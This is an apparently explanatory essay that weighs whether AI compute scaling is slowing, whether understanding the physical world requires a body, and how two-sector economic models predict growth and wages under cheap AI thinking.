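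| Computing used to train a leading model | 5 times as high | More spending and better chips |

The speed figure comes from Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. He measured 16-bit performance throughout, so switching to lower-precision numbers cannot explain the gain. The performance-per-watt figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

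The best test is performance per dollar, because Dettmers said it peaked in 2018. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations by halving the bits scores no higher. By this measure, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025 bought 3.7 times as much performance, after inflation, as a dollar spent on its A100 in early 2023. Both chips are newer than 2018, so by this measure performance per dollar did not peak that year. Part of the gain seems to come from the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic, which Dettmers would call a one-off feature, but the slightly older GB200 already offered 2.8 times the A100's performance per dollar.

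The performance of AI chips per dollar roughly doubled each year after mid-2024, as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. It had risen only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, which could have suggested that progress had stopped. Epoch AI warns that these figures use the manufacturers' peak speeds, which real programs rarely reach. Google's TPU v6e chip had about 2.5 times the GB300's performance per dollar, but Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google paid to have it made, while the GB300's price included Nvidia's profit.

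Dettmers also wrote that the world had "essentially seen the last generation of significant GPU improvements". Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. gu-log's *NVIDIA's Compute Magic* (2026) cites estimates from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis that 8-bit performance per watt rose 47% from the H100's generation to Blackwell and 83% from Blackwell to Rubin. If those specifications hold up in use, improvement is speeding up.

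Nvidia's marketing figures are much higher. *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* claims that Blackwell produces up to 50 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation when running one model. A 47% gain in 8-bit arithmetic can account for only a small part of that. The rest must come from things like software, 4-bit numbers, better memory and faster connections between chips, so the figure of 50 is a poor test of whether GPUs themselves have improved.

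Algorithms have improved faster than chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three estimates that each imply the computing needed for a given result halves about every six to eight months. They don't all measure the same thing, since one concerns training while another starts from the price of using a model and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch AI found that the price of using a model at a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Even at the low end, if chips improve by 49% a year, a factor of six is left to be explained by other causes, such as better algorithms, smaller models and competition. This is hard to reconcile with Dettmers's view that there is little left to gain from designing better models or running them more efficiently.

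Most of the growth in computing used for training comes from spending. If companies froze their budgets and it grew only by the remaining factor of about 1.4 a year, a fivefold increase would take four and a half years instead of one. Spending also drives most of the growth at individual sites. Since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for electrical power every ten. Computing therefore grew about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so only about 43% a year came from getting more computing out of each watt. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing grew about fourfold a year. Dettmers was right that companies were buying most of the growth, although chips had not stopped improving, as he claimed they had.

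### Unused capacity in existing chips

Dan Fu, an assistant professor at the University of California San Diego, replied to Dettmers within a week. Fu also leads Together AI's work on kernels, the small programs that run directly on a chip. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that better software could get much more out of the same chips, because leading training runs often use only about 20% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and running a finished model often uses less than 10%.

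Engineers have already done this once, using software alone. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports that H100 chips used 34% of their capacity to train a model of GPT-3's design in January 2024 and 54% that December, which made training 57% faster. The newer models that Fu had in mind, such as DeepSeek-V3, may never reach 54%, because they use only part of their network for each word and move more data around. If they did, training would be 2.7 times as fast, which equals about seven months of growth at the current rate of fivefold a year. That gain would be useful, but companies can make it only once, much like the one-off features that Dettmers describes.

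Fu's other argument was that models lag behind hardware. The models people used in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and no finished model had yet come from clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs. The steady rise of the Capabilities Index through 2026 fits this argument, although better algorithms and larger budgets could also explain it.

New chips can also take a long time to become useful. SemiAnalysis calculated in August 2025 that a GB200 system had to be 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to justify its higher cost. Faults and immature software had so far kept anyone from using it for the largest training runs.

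### How long companies can keep scaling

Dettmers predicted that scaling would last one or two more years. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. In November 2026, the largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had as much computing power as 1.5 million H100 chips. Using 40% of its capacity, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days.

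In 100 days the same site could do about ten times as much training as Grok 4 received. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run of that size would be expected around the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, enough for a 100-day run about 26 times the size of Grok 4's. On the same trend, a run of that size would be expected in mid-2027, so a company using only one site might fall at least six months behind. It could catch up by training for longer or by linking several sites. Hardware that exists or is under construction therefore allows scaling to continue into 2028, slightly longer than Dettmers predicted.

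This shows only what companies could do. They publish little about their actual training runs, and the fivefold trend is an average since 2020, which could hide a recent slowdown.

Money may be a tighter limit than hardware. If a training run costs $1 billion and the cost grows 3.5-fold each year, a run would cost $150 billion after four years and $1.8 trillion after six. Total investment is growing much more slowly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or grown about 60% a year. Spending on training can grow faster than total investment only while its share of that investment keeps rising. So Dettmers is right that the present rate cannot last, even if he puts the end too early.

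Demand from users competes for the same chips. Epoch AI asked in May 2026 whether a "compute crunch" was coming and found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. It expected a shortage to raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. Their results would not necessarily get worse, because small models improve fast enough to soon match today's best.

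### Electricity

The world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. GPUs account for about 40% of the power these data centres use. Halving GPUs' energy use would therefore cut a site's total by about 20%, unless cooling and other equipment also used less.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. Epoch AI estimates that a 1.1-gigawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion, or $7 billion a year if spread over five years. Running the site at full power would cost about $0.7 billion a year at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour, so doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by only about 9%. A company with costs like these can afford to pay far more for power than most other customers.

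Buyers can't get equipment that doesn't exist, however much they are willing to pay. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains why manufacturers of turbines, transformers and switchgear hesitate to expand. Their factories take decades to pay for themselves at ordinary profit margins, and they have lost money after past surges in demand. Building a turbine factory for a boom that might last five years would be a large risk.

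Permits can also hold up construction. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest risk to American data-centre construction in 2028. A month earlier it had forecast that data centres would add 50 gigawatts in 2027. At full power all year, that much capacity would use about 440 terawatt-hours. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* cites an International Energy Agency projection that all data centres would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. Both forecasts can be right only if much of the new capacity runs well below full power or construction slows after 2027.

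### Limits that exist and limits that are near

A physical limit can be real but too distant to affect the next few years. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that the main limit on AI in the coming decades will be the Earth's ability to shed waste heat, not data or money. They accept that solar and wind power avoid much of the problem, because that energy would have reached the Earth anyway.

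The table compares that limit with three others, using round numbers. It assumes that energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, that AI's total power use starts at 30 gigawatts and doubles every year, and that the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year.

| Limit | Growth still possible | Years until AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, if each FLOP erases 16 bits | 10 million-fold in efficiency | 48 |
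| Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 40,000-fold in power | 15 |
| All the electricity the world now generates | 115-fold in power | 7 |
| A training run that costs $1 trillion, starting from $1 billion | 1,000-fold in cost | 5.5 |

These calculations are not forecasts, but they show that budgets and electricity would stop the current trends long before heat did. The limits set by the basic physics of computing are further away still. Extra heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by roughly 0.7°C before any knock-on effects, but to produce that much heat, AI would have to use about 350 times the world's present electricity supply. Dettmers's phrase "physically infeasible" covers all of these limits, but the ones that could matter by 2028 mostly involve money, factories and permits.

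### From slower progress to no AGI

Suppose that Dettmers is right and the supply of computing stops growing in 2027. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after two years the same chips could support models that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start, and after five years, 243 times as much. Progress in algorithms would probably slow too, since researchers need computing to test their ideas. But AI would keep getting more capable on a fixed supply of chips unless that progress almost stopped.

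Dettmers gives thin evidence that algorithms are near their limit. He says that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is "close to physically optimal" because it combines nearby and distant information in the simplest way. That may explain why the design has lasted, but he doesn't calculate how much computing a model needs to match a person. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the limit lies above or below human ability. The human brain shows that a physical system can reach that level on about 20 watts. Dettmers replies that silicon could never fit that much computing into such a small space, but a data centre can be far larger than a brain and use far more power.

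Dettmers is more persuasive against runaway improvement. A system that designs better chips still has to wait for someone to manufacture and test them, and diminishing returns would slow a machine as well as a human engineer. These limits could make progress gradual, but they don't show how far it can go.

He does think that current AI is useful. In a debate with Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he urged listeners to "use agents or be left behind". Both men thought that AI's effects would depend on how widely people used it.

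Dettmers thinks AGI should include physical work. If it does, chips and power may not be the only limits on progress. He argues that robots learn from data about the physical world, which costs far more to collect than text, and that a shortage of this data will hold them back even if computing becomes cheap.

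## Does understanding the physical world require a body?

A lack of physical data may also be a problem for programs that never control a robot. A system that has learned only from text has never seen or touched the things its words refer to, so it may not know what those words mean, however well it uses them.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines every Chinese word in more Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on what they know about the world, as codebreakers sometimes do with ancient scripts. Harnad thought that someone with no first language could never do it, because each definition would lead only to more meaningless characters. A library of everything ever written in Chinese wouldn't help either.

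Grounding is the link that gives a symbol its meaning by tying it to something outside the symbol system. Harnad proposed building this link from the senses in three stages:

1. The system forms a copy of what reaches its senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. It can then tell how alike two views are.
2. It learns which features distinguish horses from mules, giraffes and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them.
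3. It combines names that it has already grounded. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could identify a zebra on first seeing one.

The third stage greatly reduces how much a learner has to experience directly. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues treated dictionaries as networks of words that define other words. They found that about 1% of the words, or about 500 in a dictionary of 50,000, were enough to define all the rest.

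Harnad's first two stages need senses but not limbs. He expected movement to matter too but left it out of his sketch, so a camera connected to a learning program could in principle do what he describes. He also said that grounding is a problem for people who want to model the mind, not for AI in general. If an ungrounded program does everything its users want, they have no reason to demand that its symbols mean anything to it. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still expect ungrounded programs to do much valuable work.

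Harnad (2024) applies the argument to ChatGPT in *Language Writ Large*. He was surprised by its abilities, and suggests that regularities in language that show up only in enormous amounts of text help it do so well without senses. He still denies that it understands, partly because understanding a sentence feels like something to a person and he thinks ChatGPT feels nothing. Experiments on what a system can do reveal little about whether it feels anything, but they can show how much it has learned about the world from text.

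### Grounding without a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (January 2026), Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan of the University of Southern California agree that intelligence needs grounding but deny that it needs a body. They argue that an agent can ground its symbols in any outside environment that responds consistently. A programming environment that rejects faulty code would seem to qualify. They call an agent intelligent if it has four properties, and argue that it could have each without a body.

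| Property | Does it need grounding? | Why it doesn't need a body |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because the agent has to rank some outcomes above others | Goals can concern data or money, and even survival is just one long and difficult goal |
| Prediction | No, because language models predict text well from statistics alone | Statistics can predict any digital signal |
| Understanding of causes | Yes, because the agent has to act and observe what changes | It can act on software |
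| Learning from experience | Yes, because it needs feedback on which outcomes are better | Programs have mastered chess and Go by trial and error |

They then imagine a language model on a server that can browse the internet, keep notes in files and write its own tools. A cooperative human asks it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent might sell code repairs or data processing, work out which pays best, and do more of that. The human transfers money and gets past websites' checks for bots, but only on the agent's instructions, so that all the ideas come from the agent.

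The argument depends heavily on the choice of four properties. Ma and Narayanan drew them from five published definitions of intelligence and claim that an agent with all four properties satisfies all five definitions. If so, a single bodiless agent with all four would show that intelligence doesn't require a body. Showing that intelligence requires grounding is harder, because something might be intelligent without having all four. Their only argument for that requirement is that prediction alone satisfies none of the definitions.

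They also say that an agent can be intelligent without any intuition about physical objects, because intelligence means mastering one's own environment and a digital agent's environment is digital. But Legg and Hutter's definition, one of the five, requires success in a wide range of environments. Many of those would involve simulated arms and falling blocks, and an agent without physical intuition would do badly in them.

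The other weak step is in a footnote to the money-making example. It assumes that computing and energy are so plentiful that running the agent costs almost nothing. That is reasonable in an argument about what is possible, but odd in an example about making money. If the agent charged $40 for a code repair that used $60 of computing, it would make money under the footnote's assumption but lose $20 without it.

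Efficiency matters even more for learning about the physical world. Ma and Narayanan think a program could learn physical intuition from images and sound, given enough data and computing, but they concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way. A roboticist who thinks machines need bodies in practice could therefore accept most of their paper.

### Abstract ideas and the senses

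Some people hold that even abstract thought depends on the body. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez argue that people understand mathematics by extending what they know from moving about and handling things. A child learns that combining a pile of three stones with a pile of two makes the same pile whichever she starts with. She then applies this to numbers and understands that 3 + 2 equals 2 + 3. Similarly, people think of sets as containers and of numbers as points along a path. Lakoff and Núñez argue that people understand even infinity and calculus through chains of such metaphors, and that the symbols would mean nothing to us without them.

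Computing has similar examples. Programmers call one way of storing data a "stack" because the last item in is the first out, as with a pile of plates. Someone who has carried plates quickly learns how a stack works.

This is good evidence about how people come to understand abstract ideas, but it doesn't show that every learner has to learn them the same way. The rules for a stack can be stated in full without mentioning plates. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, though it had never handled a physical object. A defender could reply that GPT-5 learned from people who had, and that it might fail where a problem calls for a new metaphor. Researchers can test that prediction, but a defender who makes this reply concedes that a system can learn a great deal of mathematics second-hand.

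Some researchers who study grounding in people also don't think it has to come from the body. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* notes that features of the situation and regularities of the environment, such as the constant downward pull of gravity, can also ground concepts.

### Maps and springs inside language models

If text alone carries knowledge of the physical world, researchers should be able to find some of it inside a language model. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for knowledge of where places are in the Llama 2 models, which had learned from text. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. They then fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates latitude and longitude from those numbers, and tested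 it on places they had not used to fit it.

For the largest model, with 70 billion adjustable numbers, the probe's R² was 0.911, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position. It was 0.835 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.359 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later used some of the same data to look for curved representations of space and time in the smallest of these models.

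A probe can score well even if the model stores only which country each place is in, because the probe itself can learn where each country lies. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes with one country left out, then tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct spot than it put the place itself. Random guessing would give about 50%. For the largest model, leaving the country out raised this share from 7% to 16%, so the probe did worse but still much better than chance. It tended to put the missing country in the right direction but the wrong position, which they consider weak evidence that the model had its own map.

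Song, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, tested whether a language model can predict motion, which a map doesn't show. They simulated three weights connected by springs and gave Qwen3-14B the weights' positions as a list of numbers covering between 32 and 512 moments. For each of the next 32 moments, they gave it the positions of the first two weights and asked for the position of the third. Its predictions improved as the list got longer.

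Song and colleagues also found activations that rose and fell with the system's energy. The list contained only positions, and energy depends on speeds and on how far the springs have stretched, so the model could not have copied it from the list. They estimated that activations that tracked energy more closely also had more influence on the predictions. This is suggestive, but a network has thousands of activations, and some will match almost any quantity. To guard against this, they compared the activations with random values. A stronger test would be to change the activations that track energy and see whether the predicted motion changed as the laws of physics require.

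A model can also predict motion well without having learned the law behind it. Song and colleagues cite work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who trained a smaller network of the same general kind on planetary orbits. The network failed to apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to new physics tasks.

### What text leaves out

Bodily sensation is a harder test than geography of what can be learned from text. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,442 words in the same way that thousands of people had. Some questions were about qualities such as how exciting a word is, and others were about how strongly people experience the thing it names in ways such as by smell or through actions of the torso. The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual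 people as closely as those people agreed with one another.

| Model | Trained on images? | General qualities matched, out of 7 | Senses matched, out of 6 | Kinds of movement matched, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

In their commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that the two models trained on images did better on vision-related qualities. But Gemini was also trained on images and still didn't match people on any sense, so GPT-4's advantage may come partly from its size or other training. All four models are now old. Xu and colleagues also discuss studies showing that people born with little or no sight can understand colour words much as sighted people do, which suggests that language can make up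 for some missing experience.

Extra training can close much of the gap without a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's sensorimotor ratings of English words and tested it on other words. The correlation between the model's pattern of word similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.577, so the model had learned more than individual words' ratings. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved the model's ratings of movement.

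However, training on similar information in question-and-answer form hardly improved the model's ratings. A person who knows what shouting involves can usually use that knowledge however the question is asked. The ratings also came from people with bodies, so the study shows that a model can learn about sensation from reports, but not that this learning is possible without someone having had the experience.

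### Predicting what objects will do

Tests of intuitive physics cover things every toddler learns, such as that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen. *Pixels to Principles* (2025) tested models that take in both video and text. Most did no better than random guessing on the yes-or-no questions in a test called GRASP. One small version of Qwen 2.5 got 51.5% right when it reasoned step by step. The models often described things that weren't in the videos or missed things that were, so some of their errors may have come from misperceiving the videos rather than misunderstanding physics.

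*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) reviews a wider set of tests and concludes that being good at reasoning in language generally doesn't make a model reliable at physical prediction and control, and that models rarely come close to human performance.

Models that generate video have a similar problem. They fail tests of whether their videos obey physics, even though their activations contain physical information. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) probed the activations of three such models and recovered an object's speed, direction of motion and momentum, as well as the strength of gravity. Altering the activations along the directions the probes had found also changed how objects moved in the videos.

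These results weaken both simple positions. Models learn more about the physical world from text and video than the dictionary argument suggests, but they don't reliably use what they learn. If they only need to learn to use knowledge they already have, different training might teach them this without a robot. But practice at acting might be the best way to learn it, and probes can't distinguish between these possibilities.

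### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but hard to make them match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. People have proposed at least three explanations.

Moravec's own explanation was evolution. Sight and movement have been evolving in animals for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He thought the old skills feel effortless because the brain does them so well, which hides how difficult they are.

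Another explanation is the amount of information involved. A program can store the position of every chess piece in about 240 bits. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits uncompressed, and a robot may have to process 30 of them a second. Ma and Narayanan argue that this obstacle is practical rather than fundamental, because a computer can reconstruct a continuous signal exactly if it samples it at more than twice the signal's highest frequency.

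The third explanation is a lack of training data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which would take a person roughly 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist said it had collected 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of data on people and machines handling objects. An hour of video contains far more raw information than an hour of reading, so the gap is hard to measure, but nobody has a record of hand movements and forces as large as the internet's supply of text.

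The data explanation fits recent progress best. Robots now walk and jump well, although evolution would lead us to expect walking to be harder for them than handling tools, because it is the older skill. *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence* (Rus, 2025) describes a robot at Carnegie Mellon University that uses a single camera to jump onto obstacles twice its height. Engineers can simulate legs on hard ground quite accurately, so a walking robot can practise millions of times on a computer. Cloth, food and tangled cables are much harder to simulate. Speech and face recognition are also old skills, and computers became good at them once researchers had enough recordings.

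### Robots in unfamiliar places

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) reported that this raised the success rate in unfamiliar situations to 62%, from 32% with the company's earlier system. The company was testing its own robot, but the result is some of the most direct evidence that knowledge acquired without a body can help control one.

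The variety of training data seems to matter more than its amount. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 trials. Performance improved predictably as the training data covered more places and objects, but adding demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. In one afternoon, four people collected enough data for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at two simple tasks in new places with new objects.

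Physical Intelligence reported a similar result for homes in *π0.5* (2025). The company trained a model on about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots with arms, along with much more data from other robots and the internet. It then tested the model on tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. After training in about 100 places, the model did roughly as well in new homes as a version trained in those homes. In a later 2025 paper, the company said an improved model had made espresso for 13 hours and assembled boxes for a factory.

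Results from outside tests were weaker. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version of the company's earlier model, π0, on everyday tasks in their laboratory. Over more than 300 trials, it completed about 42% of a task on average. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed on 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winner, which had built on π0.5, scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks. Long tasks are hard partly because errors add up. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time.

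Rus, who directs MIT's main AI laboratory, thinks that standard models lack any grasp of physics and that robots need a different kind of model. Her group trained two drones to find objects in a summer forest, one with a standard model and one with its own "liquid network", which keeps adapting after training. Both found the objects in the summer forest, but only the one with the liquid network succeeded in winter or in a city. She gives no success rates, and her laboratory was testing its own invention, so the test is weak evidence of how large the advantage is.

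Driverless cars, which Rus also cited as an example of how hard the physical world is for AI, have progressed further than household robots. A 2025 study by Waymo employees analyzed 56.7 million miles that the company's cars drove without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. However, Waymo chose where its cars drove, and a car needs to control only its steering and speed. Driving also mostly requires avoiding contact with objects, while a robot that washes dishes has to handle them constantly.

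### Evidence that would favour each side

A robot's failure at a physical task doesn't show that it lacks understanding. It may know that a glass will slip and still have a gripper too clumsy to hold it. To test understanding separately from dexterity, researchers could ask a system to predict what will happen, or have it direct a person whose hands work well.

In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested people born without arms or with severely shortened ones. These participants could recognise, predict and remember other people's arm movements as well as anyone else. So a person can understand an action without ever having performed it, although these participants had moved their bodies in other ways all their lives.

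A 1963 experiment suggests that moving matters for some skills. Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for sessions in which one kitten walked around inside a patterned drum and pulled the other along in a small basket. Both saw much the same things. The kittens that had walked learned to reach out their paws when approaching a surface, but the passengers did not until they had spent some time moving freely.

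Researchers could run the same kind of comparison on AI. One system would control a robot and choose what to try, while an identical system would learn from recordings of everything the first one saw and did. If the first system predicted the effects of new actions much better, and kept that lead no matter how many recordings the second received, that would be strong evidence that understanding requires acting. Researchers could then give the first system a simulated robot to find out whether the action has to be physical.

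The case for a body would be much weaker if the system that only watched caught up, or if a model trained only on text and video matched people on unfamiliar physical problems. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) applies the same standard to language, arguing that if grounded and ungrounded models don't measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question at hand.

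The watcher might also catch up, but only after, say, 50 times as many hours of recordings. A body would then make learning more efficient but wouldn't be necessary, and a developer would have to compare the price of 50 hours of video with that of one hour on a robot.

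## What happens to growth and wages when thinking is cheap and physical work is not

Suppose programs learn to do most mental work long before robots learn to do most physical work. A company could then have a thousand good plans for a factory and still have to wait for someone to pour the concrete. Economists have begun to model economies like this, and their forecasts range from a bounded rise in output to growth about ten times as fast as today's. The economists disagree mainly about how far extra thinking can make up for missing physical work, and about whether the physical side of the economy can itself grow quickly.

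### An economy with two sectors

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), neuroscientist Konrad Kording and labour economist Ioana Marinescu, both at the University of Pennsylvania, divide the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. The intelligence sector covers everything people can do remotely by processing information. The physical sector covers work that needs a body, a machine or someone's presence.

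Kording and Marinescu count surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in a live courtroom as physical work because someone has to be there, even though all three take a great deal of thought. Their division therefore differs from the usual one between office work and manual work. They still expect the intelligence sector to be large, since about 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

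Each sector combines workers with its own kind of capital. The physical sector uses capital such as machines and buildings. The intelligence sector uses AI capital, which Kording and Marinescu measure roughly as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI can take over intelligence tasks one after another, but machines replace people much less easily in physical work. Workers move freely between the sectors, so both must pay the same wage.

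The two sectors' outputs then combine to produce everything people buy. A school needs lesson plans and a teacher in the room. A restaurant needs recipes and a cook, and better recipes help the cook but can't replace the cook's work.

### How easily thinking replaces physical work

Kording and Marinescu use a standard formula for combining two inputs:

$$Y = \left(aP^{\rho} + (1-a)I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

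- Y is total output.
- P is the output of the physical sector and I the output of the intelligence sector.
- a is the weight on the physical sector, between 0 and 1. When P and I are equal, it is also the physical sector's share of total income.
- ρ (rho) is a number below 1 that sets how easily one input can take the place of the other.

Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). An elasticity of 2 means that when the price of one input falls by 1% relative to the other, buyers use about 2% more of it relative to the other. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, like cooks and recipes, and those with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, like trains and buses.

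Suppose a = 0.5, P = 1 and only I grows. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/I). When I is 10, output is 1/0.55, or about 1.82. As I grows, 0.5/I shrinks toward zero, so output approaches 2 but can never exceed it. If the elasticity is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output has no upper limit.

| Intelligence output (I) | Total output, elasticity 0.5 | Physical sector's share of income | Total output, elasticity 2 | Physical sector's share of income |
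|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% | 4.3 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 99.9% | 266 | 3% |

Kording and Marinescu call the first pattern intelligence saturation, meaning that extra intelligence adds less and less while physical inputs stay fixed. They give the example of a baseball batter who could have a perfect brain and still miss balls that are out of reach. Saturation also appears in the income shares, because when the inputs are complements, the abundant one becomes so cheap that nearly all the income goes to the scarce one.

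If the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling, but that ceiling can be very high. It equals P × *a*^(1/ρ). The next table gives the ceiling when P is 1, so each figure is also the largest multiple by which output can grow from a starting level of 1.

| Elasticity | Ceiling if a = 0.5 | Ceiling if a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 512 | About 2 million |

Showing that thinking and physical work are complements therefore doesn't show that physical work would limit growth in practice. They are still complements at an elasticity of substitution of 0.9, but the ceiling on output would then be two million times its starting level, too high to limit any economy that people can now imagine.

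### Where the elasticity comes from

Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6 between physical and intelligence output. Nobody has measured this elasticity directly, so they borrowed a figure that Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated in 2021 for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles intelligence.

The match is loose, because much factory labour is lifting, fitting and welding, which belongs in the physical sector by Kording and Marinescu's own definition. An estimate based on how manufacturers used workers and machines in the past may also be a poor guide to what would happen if thinking became a thousand times cheaper.

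The weight is even less certain. Kording and Marinescu set *a* to 0.2, a value they describe as "set to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". With an elasticity of 0.6, this gives a ceiling of about 11 times P. At 2% growth a year, an economy would take about 120 years to grow elevenfold.

It could also get there quickly. If AI capital doubled every six months, as in one of their simulations, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years. If intelligence output kept pace, total output would rise roughly tenfold in that time, or about 60% a year. Kording and Marinescu are right that growth would then level off, because there would be little left to gain. But by then the economy would already have changed more than most economists expect it to this century. We therefore can't infer much about how large or sudden AI's effect could be from their conclusion that it will be "bounded".

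### Why wages rise and then fall

In their baseline simulation, Kording and Marinescu keep physical capital and AI capital fixed and let AI take over a growing share of intelligence tasks. Automation raises intelligence output, which makes physical work more valuable and pushes wages up. But it also pushes people out of intelligence jobs and into physical ones, where more workers share the same machines and buildings. Each additional worker then adds less output, which pushes wages down.

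With the baseline elasticities, wages rise if total output grows by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers, and fall if it grows by a smaller one. If output rises by 10% and the number of physical workers by 6%, wages rise by about 6%. If output rises by 6% and the number of physical workers by 10%, wages fall by about 6%.

Early on, output gains easily outweigh the effect of displacement on wages, because AI is plentiful and automating the first tasks raises output greatly. Later, the physical sector becomes the bottleneck, so more intelligence adds less output while displaced workers keep moving into physical work. With the model's baseline values, wages are about a third higher than at the start when AI does 30% of intelligence tasks. When AI does all of them, wages are only about 7% higher than at the start, although output has risen nearly sixfold, and workers' share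 of income has fallen from about 86% to 16%. Real economies start with a much lower labour share than 86%, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

The fall in wages depends on several assumptions. With a weight of 0.35 on the physical sector instead of 0.2, wages rise throughout automation. Doubling the physical capital raises the wage peak. The fall also disappears at the baseline elasticity if AI capital keeps growing while automation proceeds, even if it doubles only every two years. In that simulation, wages rise and then level off.

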